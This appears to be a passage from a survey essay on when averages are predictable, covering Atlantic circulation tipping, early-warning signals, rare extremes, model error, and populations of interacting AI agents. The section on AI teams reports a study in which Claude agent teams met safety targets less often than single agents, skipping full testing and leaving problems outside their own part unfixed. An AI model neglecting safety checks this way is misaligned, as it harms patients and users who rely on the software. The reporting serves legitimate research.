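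The real climate is probably not fully intransitive. Lorenz, in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* (1990), argued that the changing seasons break up any established summer circulation, so a different one may develop the following year. Ice ages also seem less spontaneous than the conjecture suggests, since Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton showed in 1976 that their timing follows slow changes in the Earth's orbit. A better candidate for spontaneous change is the abrupt temperature shifts around the North Atlantic during the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Many researchers think changes in Atlantic currents played a part in them.

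### Gradual change and sudden response

A regime can also end because slowly changing conditions remove it. The simplest mechanism is a *fold bifurcation*, which Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, writes as

dx/dt = −(x² + μ).

Here x describes the state of the system and μ the outside conditions. While μ is negative, x has a stable resting value at √(−μ) and an unstable one at −√(−μ). As μ rises, the two values approach each other, meet at μ = 0 and then disappear. A tiny further rise sends x far away, towards some other state. This equation holds only near the fold, so it doesn't include that state. Reversing the rise usually doesn't bring the system back.

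Close to the stable value, a small disturbance fades at the rate 2√(−μ), which falls to zero at the fold. This *critical slowing down* is the basis of most proposed early-warning signals. If the system is subject to continual random disturbances, its variance grows and its successive values become more alike as it approaches the fold.

| μ | Stable value | Recovery rate | Variance, relative to μ = −1 | Correlation after one time unit |
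|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| −0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

The best-studied possible case is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). It carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser. A weaker circulation brings less salt north, which weakens the circulation further.

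### How much will the Atlantic circulation weaken?

Climate models consistently project that the AMOC will weaken but differ on how much, so researchers have used observations to judge which models to trust. Bonan, Thompson and colleagues (2025) found in *Observational constraints imply limited future Atlantic meridional overturning circulation weakening* that models with a stronger circulation today project a larger decline. In those models the North Atlantic's layers are less distinct, so changes at the surface reach deeper. Using the observed strength of the circulation, they estimated that it will weaken by 18–43% by the end of the century, regardless of emissions.

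In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues used more observations, including patterns of sea temperature and salinity, and estimated 51%, plus or minus 8. The models alone gave 32%, plus or minus 37, for the same intermediate emissions. *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026) explains the method. The two constrained ranges meet only at 43%. Both methods assume that a relation found across models holds in the real ocean, and at least one of them probably understates its uncertainty. Didier Swingedouw, a co-author, acknowledged in *Observational constraints help narrowing down uncertainty on the future of the AMOC* (EGU, 2026) that the 2026 study may underestimate observational errors.

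Whether the AMOC could collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 models after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The AMOC weakened by 20–81% but did not stop in any of them. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, and an equal amount must sink somewhere else. In most of the models, some water began to sink in the Pacific, but too little to fully replace the sinking in the Atlantic.

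*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) examines simulations that continue beyond 2100. With high emissions, the circulation shut down in all nine models. Drijfhout and colleagues defined a shutdown as a flow below 6 sverdrups (Sv; 1 Sv is a million cubic metres of water per second), while Baker and colleagues counted only a fall to zero or a reversal. A flow of 3 Sv could therefore count as a shutdown in the first study but not in the second.

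Drijfhout and colleagues also found that the AMOC later shut down in every simulation where it was below about 10 Sv in 2100. Applying this threshold to models whose runs end in 2100, they estimated that the AMOC would shut down by 2300 in 70% of models with high emissions, 37% with intermediate ones and 25% with low ones. But most of the simulations behind the threshold kept warming. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped the warming and then reversed it. In their model, the AMOC lost about 1.6 Sv per degree of warming and fell past 10 Sv at 4°C. It then held steady when temperatures did and recovered when they fell, so 10 Sv is not a point of no return in that model.

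Whether the AMOC collapses may depend as much on the speed of warming as on the amount. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a simulation in which carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year and the AMOC survived 5.5°C of warming. When carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to today's rate, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C. Slower warming gave the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface. The collapse under faster warming is an example of *rate-induced tipping*, in which a system fails to keep up with a stable state that still exists. If the real ocean behaves this way, no single warming threshold can describe the risk.

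Guo and colleagues found no such effect when they doubled and tripled the emission rate. One likely reason is that the two studies started from different states. Van Westen and colleagues suspected that their model was too stable, so they corrected for this by adding 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic, which put the model close to its fold at about 0.5 Sv. Their result shows that rate-induced collapse is possible in a detailed climate model, but its relevance to the real ocean depends on whether that correction is right.

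### Can early-warning signals help?

Statistical warnings seem attractive because they don't require a correct climate model. In 2021, Niklas Boers reported signs of critical slowing down in sea temperature and salinity records linked to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen fitted a fold equation to North Atlantic sea temperatures and estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century, with a range from 2025 to 2095. But according to Swingedouw, none of the latest generation of climate models simulates a full collapse before 2100.

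One of Lohmann's objections is that the signals depend on forcing slow enough to keep the system near its resting state. Lohmann raised μ from −1 to 1 over 15 time units in 10,000 simulations. Even in statistics calculated across all the runs, the clear warning came only after μ had passed zero. The signal was much weaker in a single run, which is all we can observe of the real ocean.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In several models, the strength of the AMOC shows no warning signs before it collapses, while other variables become more or less variable for unrelated reasons. A search of many regions for rising variance will find it in some of them by chance. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) reports that in simulations of rate-induced tipping, the usual indicators tended to give false alarms for runs in which the circulation recovered.

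Even a genuine early-warning signal doesn't show what will follow. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) builds a simple model in which sinking can stop in one region before another. Different variables gave different trends, which made it hard to tell a partial collapse from a full one or to estimate its date. Settling either question would require a realistic model of the possible outcomes, which the statistical method was supposed to make unnecessary.

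The method can't be tested on an earlier collapse because nobody has measured one. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) finds some qualitative support in the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, but these took place in a glacial climate and scientists know them only from indirect evidence. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts at a June 2026 workshop broadly agreed that the signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. Lohmann would still accept a signal as one line of evidence if theory, models and observations all pointed to the same variable. The existing estimates of a collapse date don't meet that standard.

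### Statistics that change in jumps

A fold has one threshold, but in some chaotic systems small changes in a parameter can alter the statistics at many values of that parameter. When the constant in the logistic map is lowered from 4 to 3.83, almost every run stops being chaotic and settles into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Small errors then shrink to about a third of their size every three steps. By coincidence, runs spend one third of their time below 0.25 in both cases, but the share of time between 0.25 and 0.5 drops from one sixth to zero.

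As the constant falls from 4, the chaos doesn't fade gradually but gives way to a three-step cycle and then returns. As the constant rises, the cycle first appears at 1 + √8, or about 3.828, through a fold in the rule applied three times. Just below that point, at 3.82, runs wander irregularly over a wide range. Interpolating between the statistics at 3.82 and 4 would miss the cycle.

Random disturbances make such jumps less likely. At 3.83, an unstable cycle passes within 0.02 of the stable one, so a disturbance of that size can send a run into a long irregular stretch. Frequent disturbances would make behaviour at 3.83 more like behaviour at nearby values. Weather constantly disturbs the slower parts of the climate in this way, which may help explain why many climate averages respond smoothly in large models.

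### Rare extremes

Fifty years of measurements can determine an average well and still leave the size of a once-in-a-century storm uncertain. To estimate events beyond the record, statisticians use a result about maxima. If many independent values come from one unchanging distribution, and their suitably rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution at all, that distribution has the form

P(maximum ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − m)/s]^(−1/ξ)}.

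The parameters m and s set the distribution's position and width, and the shape parameter ξ controls its tail. A negative ξ gives a hard upper limit, zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavier tail, which makes very large values more likely.

Suppose that m is 50 millimetres and s is 15 millimetres for the wettest day of each year at some place. With 50 years of data, the standard error is about 3 millimetres for the average yearly maximum and about 0.1 for ξ. If the best estimate of ξ is 0.1, both 0 and 0.2 are easily compatible with the data.

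| Average time between such events | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 84 mm | 88 mm | 93 mm |
| 100 years | 119 mm | 138 mm | 163 mm |
| 1,000 years | 154 mm | 199 mm | 274 mm |

The method also assumes that a year contains enough independent events for the limiting form to apply, and that the same processes cause the worst storms and the ordinary yearly maximum. The second assumption fails on a coast where thunderstorms cause the maximum in most years and a hurricane causes it once in a century. Global warming violates the assumption that the distribution stays the same, so researchers often let m rise with global temperature.

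That adjustment wasn't enough for the heatwave of June 2021 in western North America. The village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, 4.6°C above Canada's previous record. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip et al., 2022) fitted the distribution to earlier years and allowed for warming. The fitted distribution's upper limit was below the temperature the region then reached. When the data included 2021, the heatwave was estimated to be roughly a once-in-1,000-years event in the current climate, with a very wide margin of error.

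Large ensembles of simulations can help when the observed record is short. *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson et al., 2017) used many simulated winters in place of the few dozen observed ones and estimated a 7% chance each winter of a record-breaking month of rain in south-east England. This method avoids extrapolating from a few observed maxima, but it requires a model that simulates the worst storms realistically, and researchers can directly check the model's realism only for milder storms.

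### Slightly wrong equations

All members of an ensemble share any errors in the model's equations. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and two colleagues, 2014) argues that even a tiny error in the equations can make probabilities badly wrong. In its example, two forecasters have unlimited computing power and the same slightly uncertain measurements. The one who knows the exact equations calculates correct probabilities, but the one whose equations are slightly wrong can get very different ones.

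In their example, the second forecaster uses the logistic map to predict the number of fish in a pond. If the map's next value is f = 4x(1 − x), the true next value works out as

0.98f + 0.02f².

The two never differ by more than 0.005 in one step. Suppose both forecasters know that the starting value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. After eight steps, the logistic map gives values between 0.420 and 0.475, but the true values lie between 0.319 and 0.372, so the second forecaster gives zero probability to every value that can occur. Measuring the starting value more accurately would narrow the second forecaster's range without correcting it.

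Smith and colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They mainly criticized official British projections from 2009, which gave probabilities for local climate in 25-kilometre squares as far ahead as the 2080s. They didn't dispute that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but argued that models with known structural faults cannot support such detailed probabilities.

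*The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016) replies that the pond is a poor analogy for much of climate science. The pond's forecasters want detailed probabilities for one moment, calculated from a known starting state, whereas climate scientists often want to know how an average responds to forcing. The pond example gives this reply some support, because the logistic map's error ruins the forecast for step eight but barely affects the long-run statistics. Under the true rule, the population is below 0.25 for about 33.6% of the time in the long run, and the logistic map gives 33.3%.

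Frigg and colleagues also appealed to mathematical results showing that many systems lack *structural stability*, the property that a small change to a system's equations leaves its overall behaviour intact. *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) answers that such results don't establish how often small errors in a model spoil its forecasts. A system can lack structural stability even if most small changes to its equations leave its behaviour much the same.

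However, a small structural error can sometimes change long-run statistics substantially. Changing the logistic map's constant from 3.83 to 3.82 alters each step by at most 0.0025, half the error in the pond example, but replaces a three-step cycle with irregular motion. Neither side of the argument is therefore right in general, and the effect of structural error has to be worked out for each quantity. The effect is clearly large for the AMOC. Bonan and colleagues found that the predicted weakening depends more on the choice of model than on emissions. *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models* (McCarthy and Caesar, 2023) found that models and observations often disagree even on whether the circulation strengthened or weakened during parts of the twentieth century.

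### What the successful forecasts have in common

Forecasts of climate statistics have worked best when the system stayed in one regime and a slow driver, such as El Niño or carbon dioxide, pushed it in a known direction. In those cases, a physical constraint also limited the possible outcomes, and forecasters could check their methods against a record.

| Forecast | Stable regime | Known slow driver | Physical constraint | Record to check against |
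|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricane activity next season | largely | Pacific and Atlantic temperatures | wind shear suppresses hurricanes | more than 20 seasons of forecasts |
| Global temperature in 2050 | so far | greenhouse gases | conservation of energy | projections since 1970 |
| AMOC strength in 2100 | disputed | greenhouse gases, though their rate of increase may matter | Southern Ocean winds sustain some flow | about 20 years of direct measurements |
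| Once-in-1,000-years rainfall | changes with warming | global temperature | warmer air can hold more water vapour | much shorter than 1,000 years |

These conditions can partly make up for one another. Projections of global temperature had almost no track record in the 1970s, but conservation of energy already ruled out most large errors. The constraint on the AMOC is much looser, since the Southern Ocean winds are compatible with a decline of either 20% or 80%. Experts can therefore predict the direction of change with some confidence, but they don't know enough to give a precise probability of collapse.

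## When averages over many interacting agents are predictable

Conservation of energy keeps the global average temperature fairly steady. Physical laws like this rarely constrain averages over people or AI agents. These averages are steady only when individual differences cancel out, and how well they cancel depends on how independent the individuals are.

### Counting independent agents

Suppose that each of N agents produces a number, such as 1 if it buys a product and 0 if it doesn't. Each number has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents is ρ. The variance of the total then consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

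σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Only the second term shrinks as the population grows. With 10,000 independent agents, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01σ. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.22σ, the same as for 20 independent agents. In general, N agents are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.05 |
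|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.10σ | 0.24σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.033σ | 0.22σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.032σ | 0.22σ |

A correlation of 0.05 between two agents is hard to notice, since one agent's choice explains only 0.25% of the variance in the other's. In a large population, a correlation of this size between every pair of agents accounts for nearly all the variance of the average.

Correlation between agents limits a forecast when it comes from something the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose that 10,000 agents each buy with a probability of 40% after bad news and 60% after good news, and both kinds of news are equally likely. Before the news, the best forecast is that half will buy, and it will be wrong by about 10 percentage points however many more agents are added. The correlation between the agents' choices is 0.1²/0.5², or 0.04. Once the forecaster knows the news, the remaining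 differences between agents are independent, and the typical error falls to half a percentage point.

Correlation can also be negative. If agents avoid options that others choose, the average varies less than it would with independent agents.

### Averages that never settle

Interaction can create correlation between agents that would otherwise be unrelated. The physicist Kunihiko Kaneko found a striking case in 1990, which *Mean-Field Coupled Systems and Self-Consistent Transfer Operators* (2022) reviews. Kaneko simulated many chaotic logistic maps, each slightly influenced by the average of all of them:

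xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − ε) f(xᵢ(t)) + ε h(t).

Here f is the logistic rule, h(t) is the average of f(xⱼ(t)) over all N maps, and ε is the strength of the influence. Since chaos quickly makes individual maps unrelated, h should approach a constant as N grows, with a variance proportional to 1/N. But the variance stopped falling beyond a certain number of maps. Kaneko called this a "violation of the law of large numbers".

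The explanation comes from imagining infinitely many maps, whose values form a smooth distribution. This distribution determines the average h, which in turn changes the distribution at the next step. If this feedback has a stable fixed point, the average of a large population settles down. *Bifurcations in Globally Coupled Map Lattices* shows that the distribution can instead keep cycling, so the average cycles too, and adding more maps cannot stop it.

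*Stochastically stable globally coupled maps with bistable thermodynamic limit* (2008) reports that this effect is much smaller in simulations of coupled tent maps, and that mathematicians have proved it doesn't occur in weakly coupled maps of a smoother kind. The average can also keep fluctuating without any interaction. *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* describes separate logistic maps whose parameter changes at random. The variance of their average falls as 1/N if each map receives its own random changes, but levels off if all maps receive the same ones.

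A fluctuating average can still be predictable. If the distribution follows a regular cycle, a forecaster who knows the current stage can predict the next one without following any individual map. If the fluctuations come from random changes shared by the maps, the forecaster would have to predict those changes.

### Leaving out the detail

An average is easiest to forecast if it follows a rule of its own that doesn't require the details. Cellular automata show that such a rule can exist even when there is no known shortcut for predicting the details. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update their colours at the same time in each step. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Some of these are thought to be *computationally irreducible*, meaning the only way to find a distant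 future state is to run every step before it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler descriptions of cellular automata by merging blocks of cells into single cells. Such a description is exact if running the original automaton and then merging the cells gives the same result as merging the cells first and then running a new rule on the blocks. They found exact descriptions for automata of every degree of complexity, including one that can carry out any computation. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110, a famously complex automaton, became much simpler and predictable.

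Rule 146 is a case that can be checked by hand. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. From most starting rows, this produces an irregular pattern.

We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, and therefore only from nine in a row three steps earlier. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are black now. We can therefore predict, without simulating individual cells, that a run of 99 black blocks will lose one block at each end every three steps and disappear after 150 steps.

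The simpler description loses detail. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black, but three steps later only one in 512 is. Soon there are practically none left, and the forecast that every block will be white is correct but gives almost no information about the pattern. Calling every block white regardless of its cells would also satisfy the test for an exact description. A predictable large-scale quantity is therefore useful only if people care about it. AI weather models meet this condition when they leave out individual clouds but still predict temperature and pressure.

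### Reliable inequality, unreliable winners

When people interact in a market, some statistics can be predictable while others depend on chance. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 participants and a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight parallel markets, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same market had downloaded each song. All eight markets began with no downloads.

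The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 participants each time. In the first version, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the most downloaded song came first, which made popularity more visible.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight markets than in the independent group, which had no social information. In the second version, inequality was greater and the same song's success varied more between markets. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, as measured by downloads in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Watts later cited a song that ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one market and 40th in another.

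A simple model shows how each market can settle down to a different result. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls in any one urn soon becomes steady, but its final value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Any two draws from an urn have a correlation of 1/3, so the average of a million draws varies about as much between urns as the average of three independent draws would. Watching one urn for longer therefore gives a more precise estimate of its own final share but almost no information about the next urn's.

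The song markets were more constrained than this because the songs differed in appeal. Salganik and Watts tested how strong that constraint was in an experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking became partly true, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

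So a forecaster could have predicted from one version of the experiment that a new market of the same design would be unequal, but which song would win was much less predictable. Because each version had only eight markets, even the odds of winning are uncertain for songs of middling appeal.

### Conventions among AI agents

A similar split appears when AI agents have to agree on a name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran populations of 24 agents, all based on the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games but didn't know that they belonged to a larger population.

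With each of the four models, the agents reached a consensus on one letter. With three of the models, they did so within about 15 rounds, where a round gives each agent roughly one turn. Tests with up to 200 agents or 26 letters also ended in consensus. There were 40 runs for each of two Llama 3 models, 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Llama 2.

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 without memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which was compatible with no preference. After their first game, agents almost always repeated their letter if they had succeeded and switched if they had failed. By the third game, their reactions to mixed experiences had raised the share of M to 56.3%, and further games amplified the difference.

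With one pair of letters, M won all 40 runs. With another, F won 24 of 40, which is consistent with both letters being equally likely to win. Testing agents individually before their first game would not have distinguished these cases. A forecaster would need to measure how agents respond to different memories and then simulate the whole population, or run the population many times.

An established convention normally persisted, but enough stubborn agents, which always used another letter, could overturn it. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. In one Llama 3.1 population, the agents abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents. These experiments are therefore a much better guide to whether agents tend to reach a consensus than to how hard that consensus is to change.

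### The same model making the same choice

Copies of one language model have the same training, so they may respond alike even if they never communicate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the consequences with agents choosing between two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B could process two.

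In one test, 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to finish. When all agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round, all 12 groups behaved identically. All 16 agents first chose server A. The ten whose jobs A rejected then switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that returned to A. As in Kaneko's maps, feedback from the group made the average swing back and forth, but here a forecaster who had seen one run could have predicted the others perfectly.

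In another test, nine agents remained with one round left, and each saw a record showing that server A had just started working again. Servers A and B could together complete eight jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Instead, in four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, and groups completed about six jobs while server B was idle.

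Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt, without telling the agents to use it. In half the groups, all nine agents received the same number, and in the other half, each received a different one. Across the whole experiment, the two halves used the same set of prompts. Each row of the table covers 24 groups, or 216 choices.

| Model | Numbers within a group | Agents choosing A | Jobs completed per group |
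|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | same | 160 of 216 | 5.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | different | 158 of 216 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | same | 142 of 216 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | different | 144 of 216 | 7.25 |

The overall share of agents choosing A barely changed, but the results of individual groups changed greatly. When Sol agents shared a number, all nine chose A in 17 groups, and most chose B in the other seven. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.84 between agents in the same group. Nine such agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for averages. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents always chose A, whatever numbers they received, so their groups were easy to predict but consistently inefficient.

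The experiment also tested forecasting directly. For each of 72 conditions, the researchers estimated the probability of each choice from 11 batches of runs and used those probabilities to predict the number of jobs completed in the twelfth batch. In 38 conditions the agents' choices never varied. In the other 34, the average prediction differed from the average result by only 0.056 jobs. Treating the agents' choices as independent was therefore enough to predict the average output once the input was known.

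### Different models with similar errors

Using a variety of models only partly reduces this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

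Some of the agreement on wrong answers may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others, which would affect unrelated models too. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The measurements cover models from 2025 or earlier, each of which answered the questions once. They compare thousands of pairs of models and do not include repeated runs of an interacting population.

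Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to estimate the effect on hiring. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, because 0.75²⁰ is 0.003. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview.

The firms' overall interview rate was set at 25% in both cases. A correct forecast of that average would not have shown the difference between 0.3% and 20%, so correlation can matter even when the average is fixed.

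### Committees that drift apart

Agents that talk to one another can also turn small differences into large ones. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and chose one of three options. One set of committees used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a computer set up to remove all randomness. Rerunning a discussion with the same inputs produced an identical transcript.

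They then wrote 20 versions of each of 12 policy questions, changing only the wording or layout. The committees' preferences diverged on almost every question, and the final decision often changed. Committees whose members voted once without discussion were usually less sensitive to wording. Some of the instability therefore came from the individual models, and discussion tended to amplify it.

A second set of committees used commercial models at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. The researchers repeated the same health-policy discussion about 20 times for each design. They measured the average distance between the committees' preferences and fitted an exponential growth rate to that distance over rounds 3 to 20. The last two columns below are calculated from their rates.

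| Committee | Growth rate per round | Doubling time | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 7 rounds | 5 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

These rates are too small to show that the committees are chaotic in the way the atmosphere is. Growth of 1.5 to 5 times could also come from a steady, non-exponential drift. Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos, and they describe the growth rate as a practical measure of instability. They attribute the instability to agents repeatedly reusing earlier arguments. When agents could see only 3 past arguments instead of 15, the growth rate fell in all four questions tested.

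Diverging transcripts don't always lead to different decisions. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly altered a model's internal state when it was almost equally likely to write either of two words. This changed the text within the next ten words or word fragments in 604 of 5,120 attempts. The same treatment had no effect in any of 2,560 attempts when one word was clearly more likely.

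They followed 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The wording remained different in all 15, but only three reached a different final decision. This shows that a committee's decision can be more predictable than its transcript. It doesn't show how often decisions change in general, because they had selected these cases.

A forecaster could estimate the odds of each decision from an ensemble of runs with slightly different wordings. But for a decision reached in half of 20 runs, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

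### Teams that differ from their members

A single agent's behavior is often not enough to predict a team's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write the same two programs, one that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis and one that recommended news. Each task set a safety target and a business target that could not both be met, such as catching nearly all sepsis cases while keeping costs low.

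The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored on safety than single agents. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

| Claude model | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

The two scores measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but the models' rankings are. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. The effect had the same direction in every cell, but its size on one task did not predict its size on the other.

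The main cause on the sepsis task was *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, and less likely to fix a problem they found outside their own part. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well. Naming one agent as safety lead and having the manager write a safety document brought teams close to single agents in most cases. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

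*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that shared a limited resource, each serving a different user, with one coordinator serving all users. The comparison covered 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs each. Teams did worse on average in all four environments.

In one of the four environments, researchers' agents shared a computing budget. As team size rose from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so the average number rose only from 3.3 to 4. Teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Even so, multiplying one agent's output by the size of the team would have given a badly wrong forecast.

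Another environment was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. When each patient's information arrived in several calls, teams did worse than the coordinator with all five models, by 8 to 36 percentage points. But this result depended on the instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending a call. With Claude Opus 5, the teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios then rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% the coordinator achieved without these instructions.

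### A social network of AI agents

The largest record of interacting AI agents comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents over eight months.

Total activity would have been hard to predict from the early data. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. But attention to posts kept fading in much the same way. The researchers compared posts from the 15th of each month from February to August. In all seven groups, the growth in comments slowed roughly in proportion to a post's age, and the distribution of discussion durations was nearly identical.

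The relation between comments and votes was also stable. Posts with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit, a similar site for people, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. This difference persisted within groups of posts divided by author popularity, content and age. Other early patterns did not last. The distribution of comments per post followed a simple power law during the launch but not over the full eight months.

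The seven monthly groups are weaker evidence than seven separate runs would be, because they come from one site with overlapping users and the same ranking system. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 0.8% of posts as spam, and these contained about half of all stored comments. They also could not verify how independently the agents acted. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Agents with the same owner may have similar instructions, which would make their behavior correlated.

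Early studies disagree about how much the agents influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers. The average of these lists was almost the same from day to day, although individual posts remained very different from one another. The agents' later posts didn't become more like those that had received many votes, or like the posts the agents had commented on.

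The steady average is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that the average similarity between two posts is only 0.1 on a scale where identical posts score 1. If each day has 10,000 posts and the mix of topics doesn't change, the similarity between two daily averages is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,000) = 0.999.

The result therefore shows that the mix of topics changed little, but not that the agents had formed a common culture. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their other tests.

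*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed a month of data on 148,000 agents, found instead that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of the communities they posted in. Both studies cover the launch period, when some patterns were temporary, and they measured influence differently. The disagreement matters for forecasting because stronger influence would increase the correlation between agents.

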